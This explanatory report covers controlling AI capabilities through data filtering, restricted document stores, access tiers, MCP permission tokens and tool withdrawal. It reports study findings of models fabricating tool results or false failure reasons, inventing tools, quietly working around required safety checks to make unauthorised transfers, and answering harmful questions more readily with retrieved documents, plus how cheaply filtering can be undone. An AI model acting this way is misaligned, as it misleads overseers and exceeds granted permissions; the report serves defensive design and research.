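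A model that relies on a restricted store has to recognise when a question calls for it, despite having almost no knowledge of the subject. Rathi and Radford found encouraging evidence that this is possible. When they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the placeholder model learned to do so about twice as reliably as the unfiltered one, without refusing much else. However, filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model that has little knowledge of several hazardous subjects might therefore recognise that a question is outside its knowledge but not which store to search. The hospital's software could avoid this problem by searching every store the user is allowed to read.

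When the researchers added even a few errors to their classifier's labels, filtering became much less effective. Marking more text as medical made up for this, but it also made the models worse at everything else. The researchers warn that models much larger than theirs might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

How long the ignorance lasts depends on how researchers measure it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine, and measured how much medical text a filtered model had to train on before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model with a billion weights needed about 100,000 tokens, compared with the roughly 20 billion it had seen in pretraining. Some of this fast recovery may come from learning how medical papers are written, which is easier than learning enough medicine to answer questions. At regular intervals throughout another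 model's pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi trained it to become worse at predicting medical text. That model needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up, but this was still only about 2 million tokens.

### When a passage supplies what is missing

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with help from a Claude model. The questions were meant to be easy with the abstract but hard for non-experts without it. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract.

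This is good news for the virologists, since the store would be useless if the model couldn't understand its contents. But finding an answer in one abstract is about the easiest thing a model can do with a document. The virologists would want it to compare papers, notice a flawed method and suggest what to read next, which requires background knowledge that the filter may have removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites evidence that models may learn a subject less well from later training than from pretraining. A model that only reads a few passages while answering a request probably understands the subject even less well.

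For a company worried about misuse, the same result is a weakness, because a filtered model will also use hazardous text that someone else gives it. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped the models from answering even when they were given the abstract. No defence the researchers tested withstood combined attacks. Circuit breaking would also make the restricted store useless to the virologists, but the researchers added it as a small set of extra weights, so a company could perhaps switch it off in trusted sessions.

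### The ununlearning argument

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that removing knowledge from a model's weights can't control what the model does with its context. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which follow from the axioms. In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and a tiger is a big, striped cat. A developer who wants a model to know nothing about tigers can remove every mention of them. But the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise a zebra, so a user can describe a tiger in those terms and the model can reason about tigers again.

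In symbols, let $M$ be the original model and $\hat{M}$ the model after removal. For a question $x$ on the forbidden subject, the right context $c$ gives

$$\hat{M}(c + x) \approx M(x).$$

Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. It applies even to a model that never saw the forbidden material, and no unlearning method could do better than that. They conclude that developers will also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

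The paper has no experiments, so the strength of its argument depends on its premises. One premise is that models can use new information from their context. The open-book test supports this for simple questions, but not for difficult work.

The argument also assumes that a model can reconstruct the forbidden knowledge from what it still knows. That is true of tigers, which the example defines by a handful of features, but it is less clear for a technical subject. Rathi and Radford's models kept nearly all of their biology knowledge and still did no better than chance on medical exams, so they couldn't work out the medicine from what they knew. Much of what makes a subject hazardous is probably detail of this kind, which has to be looked up or discovered by experiment. A user would then need to already have the details and supply them to the model, since a short description wouldn't be enough.

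O'Brien and colleagues argue in another footnote that if hazardous material is easy to find with a search tool, the model probably adds little, because a person could use the tool without it. They give no measurements to support this, and it seems too strong as a general rule. People use AI models with search because the models can explain a difficult paper or combine several, and someone with bad intentions might value that too. Still, putting a paper that anyone can download in a restricted store protects very little, particularly if the assistant can also search the web.

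The last premise is that nobody checks the context. A company that runs the model on its own servers can check every document and every answer. Shumailov and colleagues expect such filters to be imperfect, because whether a passage is dangerous can depend on the text around it. Their argument still shows that removal isn't enough on its own, but it applies much more strongly to models that people run themselves.

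### Whether retrieval makes models less careful

When a model can retrieve hazardous knowledge from a store, leaving that knowledge out of its weights no longer prevents misuse. If a trusted account makes a plainly malicious request, the model has to refuse it. Several studies suggest that models refuse less reliably when they have documents to work from.

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers clearly more often with the paragraphs. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained nothing harmful, so the increase didn't come mainly from answers found in Wikipedia. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

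| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Gemma's low figures are misleading because it was poor at using documents and also refused 22% of harmless questions. Claude was the most robust of the eleven models.

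An and colleagues read a sample of the cases in which safe documents led to unsafe answers. Sometimes the model repurposed a document. For example, one model was given a text on how to counter climate change denial and wrote a speech promoting denial. In other cases the model added harmful details from its own weights, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses plain questions, doesn't carry over well to summarising sources.

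Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found the same pattern in models that do their own searching. On one set of harmful requests, a small Qwen model refused 96% without search and 55% with web search. An instruction to consider safety before searching and answering raised the latter figure to 77%. With web search, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell less, from 96% to 89%. In tests with a small Llama model, a single retrieved document caused most of the drop, and more accurate searching didn't prevent it. But these agents also had instructions to search and summarise, which the plain models lacked, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that those instructions may have caused some of the drop.

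In September 2026, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser) separated these causes more carefully. It tested five open-weight models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models gave harmful answers most often when the documents included the answer. With documents on the same topic, three models gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4 gave them slightly more often, and only Qwen-2.5 gave them much more often. In one case, Qwen-2.5 wrote that the documents didn't contain the information and then supplied it from its weights. Random documents led to the fewest harmful answers, so the length of the context can't be the main cause.

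Some of that apparent safety came only from a lack of information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish a model that declines because a request is harmful from one that declines because its documents don't cover the subject. The second model stops declining once someone provides the right document.

A filtered model should be less likely to do what Qwen did, because it has much less hazardous knowledge to add, but none of the three studies tested one, so this is a guess. A restricted store of hazardous documents also recreates the condition in which every model in *RAG-Safety-Bench* behaved worst. All three studies used small or older models, and newer ones may refuse more reliably. Until someone tests them, the hospital should assume that the model will answer any question from a trusted account, and focus on deciding who gets such an account.

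### Deciding who gets access

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes tiers of access, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask the same question about a virus, and its wording doesn't reveal who is asking. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories, and users would have to prove who they are before the system discussed that knowledge. In biology, basic knowledge would stay open to everyone, a moderately sensitive category would require an identity check, and the most sensitive would require a biosafety certificate.

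The inconvenience might be small. Wybitul estimates that only 0.85% of requests to a general assistant concern pathogens, and that an identity check would cost less than $2 per user. But the check would tie people's names to sensitive questions, and it could shut out researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates. Some harmful knowledge may also be made up of parts that are each needed for harmless work, so no access tier fits them.

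Wybitul's system has to classify each answer as the model writes it. A restricted store is simpler because a librarian can assign each document to a tier once, and software can check the user's permissions before it searches. The hospital would still need to keep restricted answers out of any shared cache.

Instead of using a store, a developer can keep the restricted knowledge in a removable part of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP block. The output of a block is

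$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the main part, which is always on, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if the user may have that subject and 0 if not. During training, text on virology always updates the virology module but updates the main part only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. With the module off, models of up to 5 billion weights behaved much like models that had never trained on the subject. A single training run could serve five groups of users, at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models.

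*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a cheaper method that leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model's weights. The model learns to answer hazardous questions only when a special marker comes before its reply, and to refuse otherwise. The company's server adds the marker, and users can't add it themselves.

| Design | Where trusted users' answers come from | How to correct one fact | Do the public weights contain the knowledge? |
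|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model and restricted store | Documents | Edit a document | Mostly not |
| Filtered public model and a full private one | The private model's weights | Retrain or edit weights | Mostly not |
| Removable modules | The modules' weights | Retrain or edit weights | Mostly not, if the developer deletes the modules first |
| Secret marker | The same weights that everyone uses | Retrain or edit weights | Yes |

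Rathi and Radford suggest the second design. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could add the missing subject back without retraining from scratch. The private model or the modules would probably serve the virologists better than a store, because the model would have learned virology properly. The store would still be easier to read, correct and audit.

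### Hosted and downloaded models

All of these access rules depend on someone running the software that enforces them. If a company hosts the model, users reach it only through the company's servers, and the company can check their permissions, filter documents and close accounts. A person who downloads an open-weight model can run it without these controls and connect it to any documents they like, and the developer can't recall the copy. Every copy still lacks the knowledge that was kept out of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe a filtered model's ability to learn from its context as a limitation when the weights are public and a useful property when they aren't.

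The hospital could download a filtered model and still run a restricted store, because it would control its own servers. Its rules would apply to its staff, but not to others who downloaded the same model.

Further training can restore the missing knowledge to the copy. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins and hardly affected predictions for others. Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if suitable data were available.

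That condition may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover relatively harmless material, cost more than $200,000 to build. They expect truly hazardous data to be harder to assemble, and they chose not to release the documents their own filter removed.

Experts have selected, checked and organized the documents in a restricted store, so a leak could be worse than if the same pages were scattered across many archives. A leak would also weaken the protection in every filtered model that people had already downloaded. The hospital's laboratory should therefore store only what its virologists use, and guard the store as carefully as its virus samples.

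The same methods would work for any subject that someone in power wants to suppress. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) makes this objection to several safety techniques, including filtering training data. A government could require developers to leave out a massacre or an opposition movement, and reserve the full record for officials. The paper adds that filtering a public dataset also affects other developers who train on it, possibly without their knowledge. A model trained without any record of an event gives users no sign that anything is missing. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing a list of the subjects it filters, without releasing the documents.

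## Granting, withdrawing and substituting tools

The checks that control who can read a restricted data store can also limit what an assistant does. Suppose a hospital's assistant can look up the pharmacy's stock and order more of a drug. Because a program outside the model carries out the model's requests, the hospital can withdraw the ordering tool without retraining the model, and the program will reject orders even if the model ignores its instructions. But this stops the orders only if the assistant has no other way to place them.

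### Permission as a token

In capability-based security, a program can use a resource only if it has a capability for it, a token that identifies the resource and the actions allowed on it. The idea dates from the 1960s, when computers began running programs for many users at once. In a design from 1966, the system kept a list of capabilities for each computation. One entry might let the computation read a segment of memory, and another might let it read and change a different segment. To use an entry, a program gave its position in the list. The supervisor, which managed all the programs, maintained the list, so a program couldn't gain a permission just by writing one down. The owner of a segment could grant other computations access to it or deny it.

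A token for the hospital's assistant could work in much the same way. Let $c$ be a token for the pharmacy's ordering system, $A$ the set of actions it allows, $S$ the limits on those actions, and $t_{\text{end}}$ the time it expires. The system carries out an action $a$ with details $x$ at time $t$ only if

$$a \in A, \quad x \in S, \quad t < t_{\text{end}} \quad \text{and} \quad c \notin R_t,$$

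where $R_t$ is the set of tokens that the hospital has revoked by then. Together, $A$ and $S$ make up the token's scope.

Suppose the token lets the assistant check stock and order up to 50 packs at a time until 6 p.m. An order for 40 packs at 2 p.m. goes through. An order for 400 fails because it exceeds the limit, and a change to a patient's prescription fails because the token doesn't allow it. If the pharmacist revokes the token at 3 p.m., every later request fails. Limits like these matter because models sometimes request things that nobody would approve. In AGENTABSTAIN, Liu and colleagues' paired test of when agents should hold back, three models requested a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

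### Tokens in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools. An MCP server provides the tools, such as the pharmacy's stock check. An MCP client, which is part of the assistant's software, sends requests to the server on a user's behalf. An authorization server asks the user for consent if necessary and issues the tokens. The model needn't receive a token. It writes the tool's name and the details of the request, and the client attaches the token. Similarly, a program in the 1966 design gave only a position in a list.

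Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token issued for a different server, so the assistant can't use its pharmacy token on the payroll system. A server also mustn't pass a client's token on to another service, so the pharmacy's server needs a separate token to order from a wholesaler.

Even with separate tokens, an attacker can exploit a server that has more permission than its users (the confused deputy problem). For example, if the pharmacy's server is allowed to order anything the wholesaler sells, an attacker who connects an app to that server could place orders with the pharmacy's permission. MCP therefore requires some intermediary servers to get the user's consent for each new client.

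When a token doesn't cover a request, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends returning an "insufficient_scope" error that lists the required permissions. A client acting for a user should then apply for a new token that combines its old permissions with the missing ones. This preserves permissions that other tasks need, but it also lets permissions accumulate. If the assistant checks stock on Monday, places an order on Tuesday and looks up a supplier's bank details on Wednesday, Wednesday's token may cover all three tasks. Someone at the hospital has to remove the permissions the assistant no longer uses.

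Authorization is optional in MCP. Tools that run on the same computer as the client normally take their credentials from that computer instead of following MCP's authorization rules. So an assistant can use MCP without anything checking its permissions.

### What revocation can't undo

Revocation can take time to work. Some servers check each token with the authorization server, so they refuse a revoked token immediately. Others check only that the token is genuine and hasn't expired. This is faster, but if the hospital issued a one-hour token at 2:00 and the pharmacist revokes it at 2:20, the assistant can keep ordering until 3:00. A five-minute token would limit the delay to five minutes, which is one reason to follow MCP's recommendation of short-lived tokens. The hospital must also revoke the refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that the client uses to get new tokens.

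Finding every place where an assistant has access can take a lot of work. An MCP extension described on the Model Context Protocol blog lets an organisation grant access to servers centrally, through the system that manages its staff's logins. Withdrawing access there should save the pharmacist from searching through each application, though tokens already in use might keep working until they expire.

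Revoking access to a tool, even immediately, doesn't remove data that the assistant has already read. Copies may remain in the assistant's context, notes or cache, as they may after a document is deleted, and the hospital can't recall a copy that the assistant has emailed to someone.

Revoking a tool doesn't reverse actions already taken with it. Several models in AGENTABSTAIN cancelled a flight before detecting that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Revoking their access to the airline at that point wouldn't have restored the booking and would have prevented them from making a new one. An operator who revokes a tool mid-task may therefore need a person to finish the task or undo the completed steps.

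The assistant may also have read other credentials while it had access. If a file contained the wholesaler's password, revoking the assistant's token leaves that password valid. According to MCP's security guidance, requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the server, so the hospital can't rely on the server to detect them. The hospital has to use its logs to work out which credentials the assistant could have seen, then replace them. It should also look for anything the assistant set up to run later, such as a weekly order that uses a different account.

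### What models report when a tool fails

Once a hospital has withdrawn a tool, the assistant may still try to use it. Sethi and colleagues studied how Gemini 2.5 Flash responds when a tool receives a valid request but returns nothing useful. They invented 16 systems and wrote 1,024 requests for information from them, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin result or a bank account balance. All the people and values were fictional, so the model couldn't know the answers from training. The software forced the model to call the tool, and retrying always produced the same useless result.

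The main analysis covered the 688 requests for something the tool was supposed to provide. A larger Gemini model graded each answer, marking it dishonest if it presented a value the result didn't support or gave a false reason for the failure, such as a policy against sharing bank balances. With an instruction to base answers on the tool's output, 14.1% of answers were dishonest, compared with 10.2% without it.

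The type of failure made a much larger difference than the instruction:

| What the tool returned | Status it reported | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| Response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| Response without the required field | OK | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
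| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |

An operator could easily cause the worst of these failures on purpose by blanking out values that a user isn't allowed to see. An explicit error like MCP's "insufficient_scope" would be safer. Software between the tool and the model could also check each result and turn the other silent failures into errors.

Developers of agent software seem to have neglected tool failure. Sethi and colleagues found no instructions for handling a failed tool in the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks. With the prompt from CrewAI, one of the nine, 24.7% of answers were dishonest.

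A short addition to the prompt, requiring the model to write a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. An instruction to check the result, without this way of reporting failure, reduced them only to 6.5%. Other software can also act on the status line. More than 99% of the answers marked "FAILED" were honest, while nearly half of those that omitted the line contained fabrications, so the hospital could block any answer without one.

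These figures come mainly from one older model, although three others responded similarly to the changes in instructions. There were also no real values for the model to remember. When a search tool explicitly refused to answer questions about real facts, some stronger models answered from memory. So an error message may stop a model from inventing a tool's result but not from getting an answer elsewhere.

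### Calls to tools that don't exist

If the operator removes a tool from the model's list, the model gets no error message and may invent the tool. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote a question for each of 296 tools that a model could answer only by using that tool, such as what time it is in a particular town. They asked the questions with no tools, then with a single irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A model failed if it made up a tool or tried to use the irrelevant one.

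| Model | Failed with no tool | Failed with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| The same model, trained to use tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| The same model, trained to reason before using tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The model trained to reason first got better at using real tools and followed other instructions almost as well as before. Training it on mathematics problems without tools also made it invent more tools. Yin and colleagues conclude that better reasoning is associated with more invented tools. The evidence is strong for Qwen2.5-7B but weaker for Qwen3-32B, where the difference between 5.1% and 8.8% with no tool is about 11 answers. All the models were small by current standards.

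An invented call can't do anything, because the program outside the model has no such tool to run. But it is dangerous if the model also invents the result. The hospital's assistant might tell the pharmacist that it has ordered more of a drug when it hasn't. The hospital can guard against this by showing confirmations directly from the ordering system. Changing the model is harder. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, instructions helped only slightly, and further training against invented calls made the model worse at its tasks.

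### Undisclosed workarounds

AGENTABSTAIN tests more capable models on both kinds of missing tool. In 34 of its pairs, Liu and colleagues removed a tool that the task required. In another 34, they left the tool in the list but made it fail every time. No other available tool could replace the ones they chose, so the right response was to report the problem and stop.

A model failed if it worked around the gap with other tools and presented the result as complete, but it could pass by clearly marking what it hadn't been able to verify. The test doesn't penalise sensible substitutes. If an agent's tool for forwarding email is broken but the agent can read the message and send its contents in a new one, Liu and colleagues expect it to do that.

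The table shows how often five of the 17 models stopped correctly, counting only pairs in which the model could complete the task when the tool worked.

| Model | Tool removed | Tool always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.5% | 31.0% |

Each figure rests on at most 34 pairs, so small differences mean little. Some failures were also harmless, because a model that stopped without explaining why didn't pass. But the large differences suggest no single way to withdraw a tool is best. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the tool was removed from the list, and GPT-5.1 did better when the tool stayed on the list but failed. The hospital would have to test both methods with its own model.

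Withdrawing a tool is especially risky when the tool performs a safety check. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a verification tool was missing but still made unauthorised $500 transfers. In another case, Opus 4.7 used a different tool to get around a required check. If the hospital wants a pharmacist to approve each order, the ordering system should require proof of approval before accepting it. An instruction in a procedure file to wait for approval wouldn't be enough, because the model might not follow it.

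Stricter instructions help, but they can also make a model too cautious. Liu and colleagues added a paragraph telling models to check each request, to stop if a check failed and never to replace a required tool with another. The share of pairs in which Gemini 3 Flash handled both tasks correctly rose from 40.1% to 62.9%. But it also held back from 11.5% of the tasks it should have done, up from 5.4%. The researchers wrote the paragraph knowing what the test covered, so an ordinary operator's instructions might work less well.

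### When another tool will do

Even a model that openly reports its workaround has still completed the task. Withdrawing a tool removes a task only if no combination of the remaining tools and the model's parametric skill, meaning what it can do from its weights alone, is enough to complete it. Let $T$ be the set of tools and $w$ the one that the operator withdraws. For any combination $U$ of the other tools, including none at all, let $p(U)$ be the chance that the model completes the task with them. The withdrawal works if

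$$\max_{U \subseteq T \setminus \{w\}} p(U) \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance of success that the operator is willing to accept.

Arithmetic is a harmless example. Suppose the hospital's accounts office asks the assistant for the cost of 4,729 boxes of gloves at $3.86 each. With a calculator, the assistant gets the exact answer, $18,253.94. If the office removes the calculator, the assistant can get the same answer by running a one-line program in the code interpreter. If the office removes the interpreter too, a spreadsheet tool could still do the multiplication.

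With no tools left, the model can write out a long multiplication. Multiplying a number with $m$ digits by one with $n$ digits takes $mn$ single-digit multiplications and roughly as many additions. If the model gets each step right with probability $q$, and mistakes are independent, the whole answer is right with probability about $q^{2mn}$. The table gives the results for two hypothetical models, one that averages one mistake per 1,000 steps and one that averages one per 10,000.

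| Size of the numbers | Steps | 1 mistake in 1,000 | 1 mistake in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits × 3 digits | 24 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 digits × 10 digits | 200 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 digits × 50 digits | 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% |

Real models will differ from this calculation, since some steps are harder than others and a model can check its work. But it shows why taking away a tool can stop a model from doing one task and not another. Without tools, either model could price the gloves. The less accurate one would almost never multiply two 50-digit numbers correctly, while the other usually would. An operator who relies on a model being unable to do a task without a tool therefore has to test again whenever the model changes.

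Withdrawing a tool can still limit how much work a model does reliably. If the less accurate model priced 10,000 orders the size of the glove order, it would get about 240 of them wrong. That many errors may stop the office from using it for the annual accounts, even though it can handle a single order.

A model can't use arithmetic to work out how many packs the pharmacy has on the shelf, so withdrawing the stock tool stops it from doing the task unless the number is available elsewhere, perhaps in a daily email. Withdrawing a tool, like switching off a retrieval store, works best for information the model never learned. It also works well for actions that only one system can perform, but badly for calculation and writing. Models have been trained to write their own search results, so the weights can partly replace even a search engine.

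Testing all 1,024 combinations of the ten remaining tools would take too long, so the hospital can leave all ten switched on, ask the assistant to complete the task, and see what it tries. If the assistant succeeds, the hospital knows which other tool to restrict. Failure shows only that the assistant didn't find a way in those attempts.

### Why general tools weaken narrow permissions

Some tools can replace many others. A shell, which runs typed commands on a computer, can do the work of a calculator, a code interpreter and a file editor. A browser can operate any website where the user is logged in. If the hospital withdraws the ordering tool but leaves the assistant a browser that is logged in to the wholesaler's site, the assistant can still fill in the order form there.

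Telling a model about a limit doesn't enforce it. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which Claude models acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. This happened because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access, although their instructions said they had none.

A permission is most reliable when the system it protects enforces it. If the assistant has its own account, the ordering system can refuse that account whether the request comes from a dedicated tool, a shell or a browser. If the assistant uses the pharmacist's login, the ordering system can't distinguish the two, so the hospital can't block the assistant without also blocking the pharmacist.

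The hospital doesn't control every system the assistant can reach, so it may also have to restrict the general tools, which makes them less useful. A shell without internet access can analyse a spreadsheet but can't download a program the analysis needs. A browser limited to ten approved sites can't open a safety notice on a manufacturer's new page.

Having a person approve each command keeps the tools general but takes time. If the assistant runs 200 commands a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, someone spends 100 minutes a day on approvals and will probably stop reading them carefully. The hospital could require approval only for actions that change something. Of the 541 tools in AGENTABSTAIN, 176 can change data and the rest only read or check it, so this rule would leave about two-thirds of them free to run. Letting the model decide when to ask would be unwise, since the models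 held back correctly 58.5% of the time on tasks that changed something, about as often as on tasks that didn't (61.8%).

A shell is harder to divide up this way, because the same tool can read a file or delete it. Software would have to check each command before running it, and a single command can start a program that does many things. For routine work such as ordering, the hospital would do better to give the assistant a few narrow tools. It could keep the shell for separate sessions on a computer with no patient records or saved passwords. The assistant could still write and test programs there, but would have much less to misuse.
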